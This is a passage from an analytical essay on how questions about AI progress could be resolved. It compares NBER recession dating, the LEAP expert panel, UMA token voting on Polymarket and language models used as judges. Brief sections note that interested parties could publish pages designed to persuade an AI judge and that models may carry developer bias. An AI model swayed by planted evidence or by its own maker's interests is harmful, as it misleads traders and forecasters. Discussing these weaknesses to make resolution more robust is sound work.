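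Hamilton's 1989 model assumes that the economy switches between two states with different average growth rates. It estimates those rates, the chance of switching and the probability that the economy was in each state in a given quarter. It doesn't assume that either state is a recession. When Romer and Romer applied a simple version to GDP from 1947 to 2019, they found one state with average growth of 3.9% a year and another with −1.6%. The economy was in the shrinking state about 14% of the time, for an average of 3.3 quarters at a stretch. These periods closely matched NBER's recessions, and the match improved when Romer and Romer added employment and unemployment.

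This is good evidence that the committee has been tracking a real economic phenomenon. When Romer and Romer ran the model on slack instead, the model and the committee disagreed most about the start of the recession that followed the 2007 peak. The model gave only a 21% probability of recession in the first quarter of 2008 and 43% in the second, while the committee counted both quarters as part of the recession.

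These comparisons use revised data, however, and algorithms perform worse on first estimates. Michaillat recounts that two prominent models did not signal the 2008 recession until January 2009, a month after the committee announced it. *Dating Business Cycle Turning Points* finds that algorithms also benefit from waiting, since one more quarter of GDP, or one more month of monthly data, reduces the risk of a wrong call.

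Michaillat tried to detect recessions faster using data on unemployment and job vacancies, which statisticians barely revise. His algorithm combines the two series in 95,832 ways and keeps the 1,028 combinations that identify every recession from 1929 to 2025 without a false alarm. It then chooses among them with the selection method that performed best in tests on past episodes held back from the data. To compare it with the committee, he reran the procedure from 1978 onward, using only data from before each episode.

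The algorithm gave an early warning of all six recessions, on average 5.2 months before the committee's announcement. Its recession probability reached 100% later, 4.8 months after a recession began, compared with 6.3 months for the committee's announcement. (Michaillat counts from the month after the peak, so his delays are a month shorter than NBER's.) The algorithm raised one false alarm, over a labour-market slowdown in 2023 and 2024. Michaillat acknowledges that he had seen the full history before he designed the test, so the next recession will be a fairer trial.

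The algorithm's speed is useful, but it does not make the committee redundant. Michaillat used NBER's dates both to train the algorithm and to score it. The 2023–24 signal counts as a false alarm only because the committee declared no recession. Hamilton's approach does not need existing recession dates, but someone still has to choose the data and decide what to do when employment and output imply different dates. Camacho and Gadea suggest that algorithms and judgment may complement each other in some cases, which seems right.

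### A committee to date AI milestones

A research institute could set up a similar committee to date the arrival of human-level AI. The committee might define it as AI systems that can do most of the intellectual work that skilled people do, in most fields, and can keep doing it reliably. Depth would be how well the systems perform compared with skilled people, diffusion would be the range of fields, and duration would be whether they sustain that performance over months of ordinary use. A system that was far better than people in nearly every field might then qualify despite a persistent weakness in one.

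The committee could track six series, as NBER does. The dates in this table are invented:

| Possible series | How it could mislead | When it first favours AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on newly written expert exams | Questions leak, or scores reach the maximum | March 2031 |
| Cost of finished work compared with human wages | Developers sell below cost | August 2031 |
| Longest task completed without help | Timing people on month-long tasks is expensive | November 2031 |
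| Share of commissioned work that clients accept without human repairs | Clients accept worse work at a lower price | June 2032 |
| How often people must step in when AI runs a process | Firms supervise more closely for legal reasons | February 2033 |
| Hours that people work in exposed occupations | An ordinary recession also cuts hours | Not by the end of 2033 |

The nearest equivalent of a peak month would be the last month in which skilled people were still ahead overall. If the committee required a majority of the six series, the milestone would fall in June 2032, when the fourth series crossed over, and the peak month would be May. But the members might decide to exclude working hours because they respond too slowly to be informative, much as NBER's committee did not wait for jobs to recover before dating the 2009 trough. Three of the remaining five series would then be enough, and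 the milestone would move to November 2031. This would change the answer to a question about whether the milestone was reached by the end of 2031 from no to yes.

The committee could avoid some disputes by keeping two chronologies, just as NBER dates months and quarters separately. One would record when a system could first do the work, and the other when people had handed most of it over. The first three series in the table mainly concern capability and the last three use, so the two dates could be years apart. Forecasters would need to know in advance which chronology would be used to resolve their question.

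### Where the analogy fails

Anyone can find the month when employment peaked without first deciding how much employment is enough. AI performance mostly rises, so a committee would have to choose a level and determine when systems passed it. In Hamilton's model, growth falls into two distinct states, which suggests that recessions are a natural category. Nobody has shown that AI progress has a similar break at human level.

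The data on AI are also much poorer. Michaillat could use monthly unemployment and vacancy rates going back to 1929, and the US payroll survey covers about 145,000 businesses and government agencies. An AI benchmark may be useful for only a few years. GPT-6 Astra's score on FrontierMath Tier 4 is nearly perfect, so the benchmark can barely show whether its successor is slightly or vastly better.

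Economists also have to replace old measures. Michaillat's vacancy series joins counts of newspaper job advertisements to a modern survey of employers, scaled so that the two agree where one takes over from the other. This works because both track job openings. AI researchers usually write a new benchmark because the old one has become too easy. When the two overlap, systems may have nearly perfect scores on the old test and very low scores on the new one, which leaves little basis for putting them on a common scale.

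NBER researchers once relied on freight car loadings and bank debits to date recessions, and they used unemployment for decades before dropping it. They kept the concept of a recession through these changes, and in the reviews that Romer and Romer describe, the dates after 1948 moved by at most three months. A committee on AI could likewise replace its benchmarks and keep its question, provided its members agreed on the concept from the start.

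The NBER committee's experience is the hardest thing for a panel on AI to match. NBER has identified 15 recessions since 1929, so its committee can compare a new downturn with earlier ones, algorithms have examples to learn from, and forecasters can study how the committee decides. Human-level AI will arrive at most once. A new committee could get some practice by dating narrower milestones, such as when machine translation matched bilingual amateurs, and publishing its reasons. Forecasters would learn how strict the members were and how they handled conflicting evidence, but would still have no precedent for how the committee would weigh one field against another to reach a single date.

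## Polling a large expert panel: the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

One forceful economist can sway a committee of eight, but would struggle to sway three hundred people who answer a survey separately. A large panel also depends less on who happens to be on it. If 60% of a large pool would vote yes, a random panel of five could easily vote no, but fewer than one in a thousand random panels of 301 would. The organisers can also publish the full spread of answers, so readers can see whether 52% or 95% of members supported a verdict, which they can't learn from NBER's announcements.

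Making a panel larger does not correct mistakes that its members share. Averaging many opinions works because people make different errors, which partly cancel out. But experts who read the same benchmark reports and talk to the same colleagues may all be wrong in the same direction.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a useful test of this approach. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, launched it in June 2025 and surveys its members about once a month. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) commit to running the surveys for at least three years. LEAP mainly collects forecasts, but its members will also serve as the adjudication panel for a few of its questions, voting on outcomes they predicted earlier.

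### Choosing the experts

The institute wanted to recruit the people policymakers would be most likely to consult about AI. It looked for computer scientists among the most-cited AI authors and those who wrote top-rated papers at leading conferences. It found economists through their publications on AI and technology, a standing panel of prominent US economists, and conferences on the economics of AI. Industry members had contributed to leading models or worked for heavily funded AI companies, and policy specialists were research staff at institutions prominent in AI debates. Invitees could also recommend others.

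The first three surveys included 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 industry staff, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. For comparison, the institute surveys 60 "superforecasters", most of whom ranked in the top 2% in earlier forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the US public. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and the institute offers prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey.

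The candidate list had about 4,000 names, so fewer than one in ten took part, and those who did were not typical. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, made up 14% of the target group but 28% of respondents to the first survey. Staff of the top AI labs made up 18% of the target group but only 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to answers from under-represented groups and found that their main results barely changed, though weighting can only correct for traits that the institute recorded.

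*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that returning to the same people may also help researchers distinguish real changes of mind from noise. If support for a verdict rose from 40% to 55%, for example, the organisers could check whether members had changed their minds or different members had taken part.

### Two questions that the panel will decide

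The answers to most LEAP questions depend on published data, with a few outside experts as a backup. The panel itself will decide the answers to two of the broadest questions.

One asks which of three scenarios best matches AI progress by the end of 2030. The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone has adopted it, so the vote will be close to a capability verdict. An ability counts only if AI is about as reliable as a professional and costs no more than the professional's salary. These are some of the differences:

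| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | AI can do about half of those that take a person 8 hours | AI can do almost all that take up to 5 days | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
| Research | Good literature reviews, few original solutions | Rapid improvements to existing technology | Years of work take days, weeks or months |
| Novels | Need heavy human rewriting | Publishable after normal editing | Good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
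| Household robots | Load a dishwasher slowly in some homes, with occasional guidance | Match most people in any US home | Beat most people in any home in the world |

The institute will hold the vote in December 2030. In 2025 it asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario. On average, experts predicted 23% for rapid and 28% for slow, which leaves about half for moderate.

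The other question concerns AGI. In April and May 2026, the institute asked panelists to estimate the probability that more than half of LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and when this would happen if it does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must be able to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, judged by 2025 human performance. Running it must also cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. A lab's internal model would not count, however capable, because it is not on sale.

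The median expert gave an 80% probability that such a majority will exist before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert's central date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a central date of 2047. These dates are conditional on the majority existing before 2100, so someone who held exactly the median expert's views would give it only a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and would not reach 50% until the late 2050s.

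These dates may prove too late. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had underestimated that progress, and superforecasters had underestimated it even more.

A footnote in the institute's announcement defines AGI differently, as a commercial system that beats the best human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This raises the human standard from the 90th percentile to the best, but drops the cost limit and the requirement to succeed in every occupation. The organisers will have to make clear which definition the voters must use.

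### The dispute over the 23% figure

Murphy and colleagues first reported in November 2025 that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario by 2030. But they had asked the experts for a share of votes, not a probability. Yarrow Bouchard, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the mistake, and titotal, a writer there, explained it in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*.

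A predicted vote share and a probability can be very different. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that she will win the election. The scenario question adds a complication, because the vote should depend on what AI can do by 2030. Consider three invented experts:

| Expert | Chance that progress is rapid | Share voting "rapid" if it is | Share voting "rapid" if it isn't | Expected vote share |
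|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| B | 5% | 80% | 20% | 23% |
| C | 23% | 86% | 20% | 35% |

The last column averages the two possible results, weighted by how likely the expert thinks each is. For Expert C, who is based on titotal's example, this gives (0.23 × 86%) + (0.77 × 20%), or about 35%. Experts A and B give the same answer, even though A thinks rapid progress is more than four times as likely as B does. A and C agree about AI, but their answers differ by 12 percentage points because C expects some panelists to misjudge what has happened.

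The average is the best answer because the institute scores these predictions by squared error. If it used absolute error instead, C should answer 20%, the more likely of the two results. Few people would work this out during a survey. The question and its scenarios fill three and a half pages, and titotal points out that nothing at the end reminds respondents what they are predicting. At least one superforecaster admitted answering the wrong question. The 23% may therefore mix predictions about votes with beliefs about AI, and nobody can now separate them.

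The team defended the design by saying that it wants to measure its experts' accuracy. People may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so the institute could not score a direct question about progress, but it can count votes. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, also argued that the panel as a whole deserves more trust than any one member. He imagined a stubborn panelist called Bob who will call progress rapid whatever happens. Researchers would learn little from Bob's own vote, but they could still learn from his prediction of how his peers will vote, and reward him if he is right. Karger added that the report's five main findings each rest on several pieces of evidence, so this error had no large effect on them.

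His last point is fair, and titotal accepted it. The argument about Bob is weaker, because a single number cannot separate Bob's view of AI from his view of his colleagues. The team corrected the three passages that described the result, and the report now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. It is still unclear what respondents had in mind when they answered.

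titotal suggested asking panelists for their own probability of each scenario first, then asking separately how the panel will vote. The institute could score the second answer and leave the first unscored. It did ask directly in a separate survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), economists gave the moderate scenario a 47% chance of being the best match for 2030 and the rapid one 14%. This is well below LEAP's 23%, as one might expect if vote predictions overstate belief in unlikely outcomes. But the two surveys asked different people, so the gap does not measure the effect of the wording.

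The AGI question avoids part of the problem because it asks for a probability, but the 80% is the probability of a majority vote rather than of AGI itself. An expert who thinks her colleagues are easily impressed might answer 80% while believing that AGI is less likely than that. The institute ignores this difference when it announces in a heading that most experts expect AGI before 2100.

### If the panel has ended by 2050

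LEAP's three-year commitment ends in 2028, two years before the scenario vote. If the panel is unavailable or its make-up has changed significantly, the institute will recruit a substitute panel of 40% computer scientists, 10% economists, 15% industry staff and 35% policy specialists, which were LEAP's proportions at the time according to the survey. But only 22% of the 339 experts in the first three surveys were computer scientists and 20% were economists, so one could argue that the make-up has already changed enough to require a substitute. The groups' forecasts differed little, which suggests that the choice of panel may not matter much, but their votes could differ more.

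The AGI question needs voters for far longer. Respondents to the first survey were 37 years old on average, so they would be about 62 in 2050 and 112 in 2100. This means panelists are partly predicting the opinions of people who haven't been recruited yet, and the rules for replacing members could affect the result as much as the technology does. Voters in 2050 will also have to compare AI with professionals of 2025, whose work few of them will remember well. The institute could help by saving samples of that work now, with records of how long it took and what it cost.

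The panel's designers also have to decide how often it votes. A single vote in 2100 could not identify the year a majority first agreed, but frequent votes make it more likely that a majority of the panel will say yes by chance before most of the field does. Suppose that 48% of the wider field accepts that AGI exists, and each year 300 randomly chosen experts vote. Each vote has about a 23% chance of producing a yes majority, and the chance of at least one such majority over three years is about 54%. Requiring a majority in two consecutive years would reduce this risk but delay the answer.

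### What a majority means

Weighting could also decide a close vote. For example, 70% of panelists with ties to effective altruism might say AGI exists, while 45% of the others agree. If the first group makes up 28% of voters, as it did in the first survey, the total is 52% and the answer is yes. If the institute reduces that group's weight to 14%, its share of the target group, the total falls to 48.5% and the answer is no. The institute normally reports weighted results, so forecasters need to know whether "more than half of panelists" refers to people or to weighted votes.

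It is harder to resolve a disagreement when members agree about the facts but read the wording differently. Suppose that by 2045 AI meets the standard in 95% of non-physical occupations. Of 300 voters, 160 take the word "every" in the definition literally and vote no, while 140 think the remaining gaps are too small to matter and vote yes. If 20 strict readers later retire and 20 lenient ones replace them, yes wins 160 to 140, even though AI has not changed. Adding voters would show more precisely how experts read the definition, but it would not make either reading correct.

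This problem has already come up in LEAP on a smaller scale. Murphy and colleagues dropped a question about AI in school lessons because forecasters had interpreted it in opposite ways. The scenarios leave even more room for interpretation, since AI could match the rapid description in software and the slow one in household robotics. Panelists are told to choose the scenario that fits best overall, but not how much weight to give each ability. Bouchard thought there was less than a 1 in 1,000 chance that AI would reach even the slow scenario by 2030, while other people told the LEAP team that AI had already reached it in 2025.

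For the scenario question, the institute can at least report the three vote shares as they are. The AGI question reduces a similar spread to yes or no, so voters' reasons matter more. LEAP already asks members to explain their forecasts in writing, and could do the same for votes. It could also ask each voter separately in what share of occupations AI meets the standard and what share would be enough.

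## Token holders and AI models as judges

LEAP's experts will lose nothing if they vote carelessly in 2030. In some prediction markets, by contrast, anyone can become a judge by buying a digital token that carries voting rights, and the rules penalise holders who vote with the minority. This has some advantages for a long-horizon question, since no appointing body has to find new judges every decade and the company that runs the market can't quietly pick a friendly committee. Holders also have a financial reason to study the evidence.

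The best-documented example is Polymarket, a site where people bet cryptocurrency on real-world events. Programs on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together, hold the bets. These programs can pay winners automatically, but they can't look up who won an election, so they need an oracle, a mechanism that reports real-world outcomes to them. Since 2022 Polymarket has relied on UMA (Universal Market Access), whose token holders settle disputed answers. Kalshi, a rival site, has its own staff decide outcomes.

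### How UMA settles a question

Suppose Polymarket runs a market on whether any company will release an AI system that passes a named exam by the end of 2027. When the answer seems clear, someone proposes it and posts a bond, usually $750. Others then have two hours to challenge it. If nobody does, the answer stands, and the proposer gets the bond back plus a reward.

A challenger has to post a bond of the same size. The first challenge cancels the proposal and opens a new request for an answer, which deals with many careless proposals without a vote. If somebody challenges the second proposal too, the question goes to the token holders. Polymarket describes a debate of 24 to 48 hours on the chat service Discord, followed by a vote that takes about 48 hours.

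*Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) lists the possible answers as yes, no, an even split, and "too early", which leaves the question open. Each vote counts in proportion to the tokens the voter has staked, meaning locked up as a deposit. Voters submit hidden answers and reveal them later, so nobody can copy early votes. An answer needs 65% of the vote to win. *Strange Judges*, an essay on the system, describes a financial penalty for voting with the minority.

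The hidden ballot works only if voters don't reveal their votes. Barron's (2026) found one market whose price seemed to move because a voter with roughly 10% of the vote had announced a "Yes" on Discord. An announcement like that gives anyone worried about ending up in the minority a reason to vote the same way.

A more basic problem is that the penalty encourages voters to agree with the majority even when they think it is wrong. Suppose a voter is certain that the AI system failed the exam, but thinks there is a 70% chance that the majority will say it passed. She has a 70% chance of paying the penalty if she votes no, and a 30% chance if she votes yes. Honesty is safest when the answer is obvious, because she can expect the others to see it too, but when the question is ambiguous, she does best by predicting the other voters. LEAP also asks its members to predict one another's votes, but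 it keeps those predictions separate from the verdict, while UMA's verdict may consist almost entirely of them.

### What it costs to corrupt a vote

Token voting is secure only if corrupting a vote costs more than it pays. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as a minimum stake. If an attacker could gain G from a false verdict and needs a share α of the vote to win, the tokens behind the vote must be worth at least G/α. UMA's threshold is 65%, so a market where a false verdict could earn someone $4 million needs about $6.2 million of stake. The attacker would then have to put at least $4 million of tokens at risk.

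The condition is harder to meet when the same tokens back several votes at once. Suppose that voters have staked $10 million in total, so an attacker needs to control $6.5 million of it, and that a false verdict in either of two markets would earn the attacker $4 million:

| | Attack on one market | Attack on both markets |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens the attacker must control | $6.5 million | $6.5 million |
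| Gain from false verdicts | $4 million | $8 million |
| Net result if the attacker forfeits all those tokens | −$2.5 million | +$1.5 million |
| Net result if the tokens lose 20% of their value | +$2.7 million | +$6.7 million |

If attackers forfeited their tokens, each market would be safe on its own, but attacking both would be profitable. Liu and colleagues' rule accounts for this by requiring $12.3 million of stake for the two markets together.

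The last row is closer to how UMA works. UMA penalises voters in the minority, so an attacker who wins the vote pays no penalty. The main deterrent is that the token should lose value once people stop trusting the oracle. A 20% fall would cost the attacker only $1.3 million, which is less than the gain from a single market.

Liu and colleagues compared the value of open bets in 3,029 challenged markets with the value of UMA's stake at the time. In 24 markets, the stake was too small to deter an attack even if the attacker would have forfeited every token used. They took the full value of the open bets as the possible gain, which probably overstates what one attacker could win. But they also counted all the available stake, although some holders don't vote.

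They propose letting anyone appeal a vote to a trusted reviewer, who could confiscate the deposits behind a clearly wrong answer and use them to compensate traders. They would also pay voters to check the evidence, and estimate that $480 or less per dispute would be enough in 99% of the markets their scheme could secure, even if checking were expensive. This brings back a committee, but only for appeals. It also works only when a question has a definite answer, as they acknowledge, because a reviewer can't fairly punish someone for choosing one of two reasonable readings. Many questions about human-level AI would not meet that requirement. For a question due in 2040, security would also depend on the token's value then, which nobody can guarantee.

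### Augur and Kleros

Augur, an older prediction-market platform, has a stronger deterrent against a dishonest majority. Its token holders stake tokens on competing answers, and the stakes rise as the dispute continues. In the most serious disputes, the platform splits into one version for each answer, and holders must choose which version to move their tokens to. The designers expect traders to abandon the version with the false answer, which would make its tokens nearly worthless. But if the question is ambiguous, more than one version could keep its supporters.

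Kleros, a blockchain arbitration service, works more like a court. It draws a small jury at random from people who have staked its token, and those who stake more are more likely to be chosen. Jurors who vote against the final majority lose tokens to those who voted with it. The losing side can pay to appeal to successively larger juries. Drawing small juries at random saves most holders from reading every case, and it makes jurors harder to bribe because nobody knows in advance who they will be. As with any small random panel, the first verdict may depend on who is drawn, but appeals reduce that risk. Kleros jurors still have the same incentive as UMA voters to guess how the others will vote.

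### Who votes, and what they have bet

Most Polymarket questions never reach the voters. Nechepurenko used blockchain records to reconstruct what happened to every question up to the end of November 2025. The records contain 184,148 requests for an answer, 159,447 proposals and 1,604 disputes, so people challenged about 1% of proposals. Only 253 of the disputes were second challenges. For these, the median time from the second challenge to settlement was about three to four days, depending on the software version, whereas NBER's committee has always taken at least four months to announce a turning point.

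Many votes are about timing. Liu and colleagues examined 3,323 UMA votes from before June 2026 and found that 54% ended in "too early", 25% in yes, 19% in no and 2% in "unknown". Their records cover a longer period than Nechepurenko's, and they probably counted disputes differently. A panel on AI could use the "too early" answer to reject a premature claim of AGI without closing the question.

Disputes have since become more common. According to Market Briefs, 230 Polymarket contracts went to a UMA ruling in April 2026, up from 79 six months earlier. In May, the Wall Street Journal investigated the people who make these rulings. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* summarises the main findings. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets (blockchain accounts) held more than half the voting power. At least 60% of active UMA voters were linked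 to Polymarket accounts, and in roughly one dispute in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the outcome. Outlook Money adds that nine wallets cast about half of the votes used to settle Polymarket questions over three years. One person can own several wallets, so the true concentration could be higher.

Barron's found conflicts of interest even more often. In 36 of 50 randomly sampled markets (72%) that UMA voters had settled over four months, some voters had active bets on the result, and their votes always matched their bets. The gap between 72% and the other newspaper's figure of about 20% is too large to be chance, so the two probably used different methods or periods.

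When votes match bets, sincere voters can't be told apart from dishonest ones, because someone who believes the answer is no has good reason both to bet on no and to vote for it. A voter known as Scout told the Journal that he routinely bets on disputes he helps to decide, and he defended the practice. Bettors have more reason than bystanders to read the rules closely, but they can also gain far more from a false verdict than they would lose by voting with the minority. A court would expect a judge in that position to withdraw.

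Polymarket replied, according to Webull, that only 0.2% of contracts lead to a UMA vote. This is a reasonable defence of the site as a whole, but it would be a weak one for a panel on AI, because the panel would exist to decide the difficult cases.

### Four disputed markets

In March 2025, a market with about $7 million in trading asked whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. Someone proposed resolving it as yes, although the two countries had not reached a qualifying agreement. Other users challenged the proposal, but UMA's process accepted it. Polymarket called this an unprecedented governance attack by a large UMA holder. Liu and colleagues conclude from the case that clear public evidence can't guarantee a correct verdict if the voting system is insecure.

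Traders disputed the meaning of "suit", a much clearer term than "AGI", in a market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear one in public between 22 May and 30 June 2025. More than $200 million changed hands. Zelenskyy attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) explain in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* that some traders called this a suit, while others objected that he wore no tie or that the pieces didn't match. The voters chose "no". Traders complained that a few large token holders had imposed a subjective reading, and UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur denied that anyone had manipulated the vote.

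The third case involved Strategy, a company known for its large holdings of bitcoin. It sold some bitcoin in May 2026, before the market's deadline, but did not disclose the sale until after the deadline. UMA's voters ruled no in a market worth about $85 million. Traders could reasonably disagree about whether the question was about the sale itself or public knowledge of it. The same dispute would arise if an AI company built a qualifying system in December 2030 and kept it secret until February.

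In June 2026, the United States and Iran announced an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz. A Polymarket contract on a peace deal required a "permanent" end to hostilities, and Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*, reported on 15 June that the outcome was in dispute. Nobody can observe on the day of an agreement whether peace will last, so voters had to decide whether a promise of permanence was enough and whether the agreement contained such a promise. A question that requires an AI system to work "reliably" will cause similar trouble unless it specifies for how long.

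A larger stake or better-behaved voters might have prevented the minerals verdict, but would have helped much less in the other three cases, where even honest voters could have disagreed. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) describes an ambiguous question that Polymarket wrote about whether it would launch its US platform before the end of that year. In November the company opened the platform to a small group of testers, and in December whether this counted as "live" went to a vote.

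### Reforms and lawsuits

In August 2025, UMA restricted who could propose answers on Polymarket. Catenaa's *UMA to Limit Polymarket Resolution Proposals to Whitelisted Users to Reduce Disputes* (2025) reported that only 37 approved addresses could do so. Nechepurenko's figures suggest the change may have helped. People challenged 0.26% of proposals on the software version that uses the new system, compared with 2.6% on an earlier version. But the two versions handled different questions at different times, so the restriction may not explain the whole difference. The restriction also made proposing less open. In September 2025, one address made 66% of proposals under the new system, though its closest equivalent in November made 45%.

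The reform did not change how token holders vote, and the number of disputes kept growing. The Defiant (2026) counted more than 1,150 disputed markets in 2026 by the time of the Strategy ruling, more than in all of 2025.

Although voting is open, Polymarket can also influence outcomes. It can publish extra context about a question after trading begins, as long as it doesn't change the question's basic intent. Nechepurenko found 1,549 official clarifications affecting 1,350 questions, and most came before anyone had proposed an answer. Administrators can also pause a question or settle it by hand, although the records show little use of these powers. A panel on AI would probably need similar powers, but forecasters should know from the start who holds them.

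The Strategy ruling led to a lawsuit against Polymarket in July 2026. That month, Vigna (2026), in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*, reported on what appears to be the same suit, which alleges that Polymarket's way of determining the truth can be manipulated.

Polymarket now avoids voting where it can. It settles short-term bets on price movements with data from Chainlink, which supplies prices to blockchains. The second version of its protocol can take results from several sources, and The Paypers reports that a planned Polymarket token might replace UMA voting. That would change who votes, but large holders could dominate the new token too. For now, disputes still go to UMA's voters, according to OpenZeppelin, a security firm that audited UMA's link to the new protocol. EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (2026) reports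 that in early December 2026, a market on whether bitcoin had moved from wallets attributed to its inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, entered final review after users challenged two proposals to resolve it as yes.

### AI models as judges

A language model can read a market's rules and search for evidence in minutes, and it owns no tokens. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) reports that UMA's own model, OOTruthBot, is about 90% accurate and costs roughly half a cent per question.

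Wen and colleagues tested five models on 259 Polymarket questions that users had disputed and that later settled. They told the models to search only for information from before UMA's decision. Each model answered each question three times, and its majority answer counted. DeepSeek V3.1 matched the final outcome on 232 questions, or 89.6%. Qwen Max matched 89.2%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched 88.0%, and the weakest model, a search version of GPT-4o, matched 71.4%.

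The researchers also asked models to predict from the rules alone which questions people would dispute. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes come mainly from events after the rules are written, such as conflicting reports. This may be partly true, but the suit market shows that a word can seem clear until someone has to apply it. Writers of AI questions can't rely on such a model to find the weak points in their wording.

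### Why agreement with UMA is not accuracy

The 89.6% figure measures how often a model reached the same answer as UMA's process. A model that correctly answered no to the minerals question would have counted as wrong. Suppose UMA's outcomes were right 95% of the time on a set of yes-or-no questions, and a model agreed with 89.6% of them. The model's true accuracy could be anywhere from 84.6%, if it repeated all of UMA's mistakes, to 94.6%, if it avoided all of them.

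The figure has other limitations. Wen and colleagues included questions with only one challenge, so the model may sometimes have matched an unchallenged second proposal rather than a vote. They don't report how many answers were no, which matters because a judge who always says no can do well on many sets of questions. They also relied on an instruction to keep the models from using later information, and a model might not have followed it perfectly.

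Kota compared models' answers with the decisions of Kalshi's staff, who have clearer sources and more accountability than anonymous token holders. On 1,189 questions, the best single model was right 82.4% of the time. Combining three models, with more weight on confident answers, raised this to only 83.4%. If three models were each right 82% of the time and made independent mistakes, a majority would be right about 91% of the time. The real models often made the same mistakes, and experts who read the same reports may do so too.

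When the models debated, their accuracy fell to about 76%, below that of every model working alone, because some models replaced right answers with other models' confident wrong ones. This is a reason to collect each model's verdict before showing it the others'. The same problem may affect UMA's voters, who debate on Discord before they vote.

Disagreement between models was more useful. When all three agreed with high confidence, on 47% of questions, they were right 97.9% of the time. The combined system averaged 83.4%, which implies about 71% accuracy on the remaining questions. Kota suggests sending those to people. The models' accuracy was highest on sports and finance, at over 92%, and was below 67% on cryptocurrency and companies. Questions about AI progress are probably more like the second group.

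Bosse and colleagues came closest to measuring accuracy, because they paid an expert forecaster to check a random sample of their system's verdicts. Three copies of Gemini 3 Pro searched the web and answered each question, and Claude Opus 4.5 provided a further answer when they disagreed. The expert found four errors in 100 questions, and the researchers estimate an error rate of about 5%, with a plausible range from 1.6% to 9.8%. Careful checking took a person 13 minutes per question on average.

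This is a good result, but the researchers kept a question only if other models gave it the top rating for lack of ambiguity and were very certain that a model could resolve it. Most questions put to a panel on human-level AI would fail this filter.

Two of the four errors were failures to annul a question that had no valid answer. The expert annulled three of the 100 questions, and the system annulled only one of those. The Gemini models would have annulled none of the full set of 1,499 questions. They tended to accept snippets from search results without checking whether the rules allowed that source. Newer, more capable models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but organisers should test whether a model will annul unanswerable questions before using it as a judge.

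### Models that judge claims about AI

These studies provide little evidence about how well models judge AI progress. Only 10 of Kota's 1,189 questions were about science and technology, and none of the 12 topics in Bosse and colleagues' set was AI. There are reasons to expect AI progress to be harder for a model to judge than sport or politics.

Every leading model comes from a company with an interest in the answer. An OpenAI model might have to decide whether OpenAI has built AGI, or whether Anthropic did so first. This could bias the verdict even without interference from the developer, because companies train their models in how to talk about AI. A model that has learned to be modest about its abilities might set the standard too high, while one that has learned from a lot of its maker's publicity might set it too low. Organisers could test for this by giving a model the same evidence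 file twice, swapping the company names the second time, and checking whether the verdict changes.

A model may also be judging its own abilities, or those of a similar model. Suppose the question is whether AI can do a lawyer's work as well as a good lawyer. A model that misses a subtle flaw in a contract will probably miss the same flaw when it grades a contract that a similar model wrote, and report that the work is fine. Using judges from several developers would help only if the models' weaknesses differ, and Kota's results suggest that they overlap a good deal. For questions like this, human specialists need to grade at least a sample of the work.

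AI judges can also be misled by the evidence they find. Much of what a search returns about a new AI system comes from the company that built it, and a model that relies on search snippets could easily treat a press release as proof. People with money on the outcome could also publish pages designed to persuade an AI judge, which would be cheaper than buying 65% of a token vote. Having people assemble the evidence file would make this harder.

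Organisers would also have to decide which model will judge. If they choose a model from 2026 and preserve it, forecasters can test now how it interprets the criteria. But by 2040 it may be far less capable than the systems it has to assess, and anyone with a stake will have had 14 years to find arguments that sway it. If organisers promise to use the best model available in 2040, forecasters have to predict the judgments of a system that nobody has built. That model might also have to judge a dispute about its own abilities.

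## Should the panel judge the event or the probability?

NBER's economists, UMA's voters and the language models that Kota tested all decide what happened. Knowing whether a catastrophe happened is not enough to assess the AI company that put its chance at 5%. If the panel judged the probability instead, its verdict could show whether the company's estimate was sensible, but that verdict would be the judges' opinion rather than a fact.

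In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock call scores based on outcomes the gold standard and scores based on other forecasters' judgments the silver standard. They want to use both, but would treat the silver standard cautiously, as an imperfect substitute. How much worse it is depends on the number of questions and how biased the judges are.

### The case for outcomes

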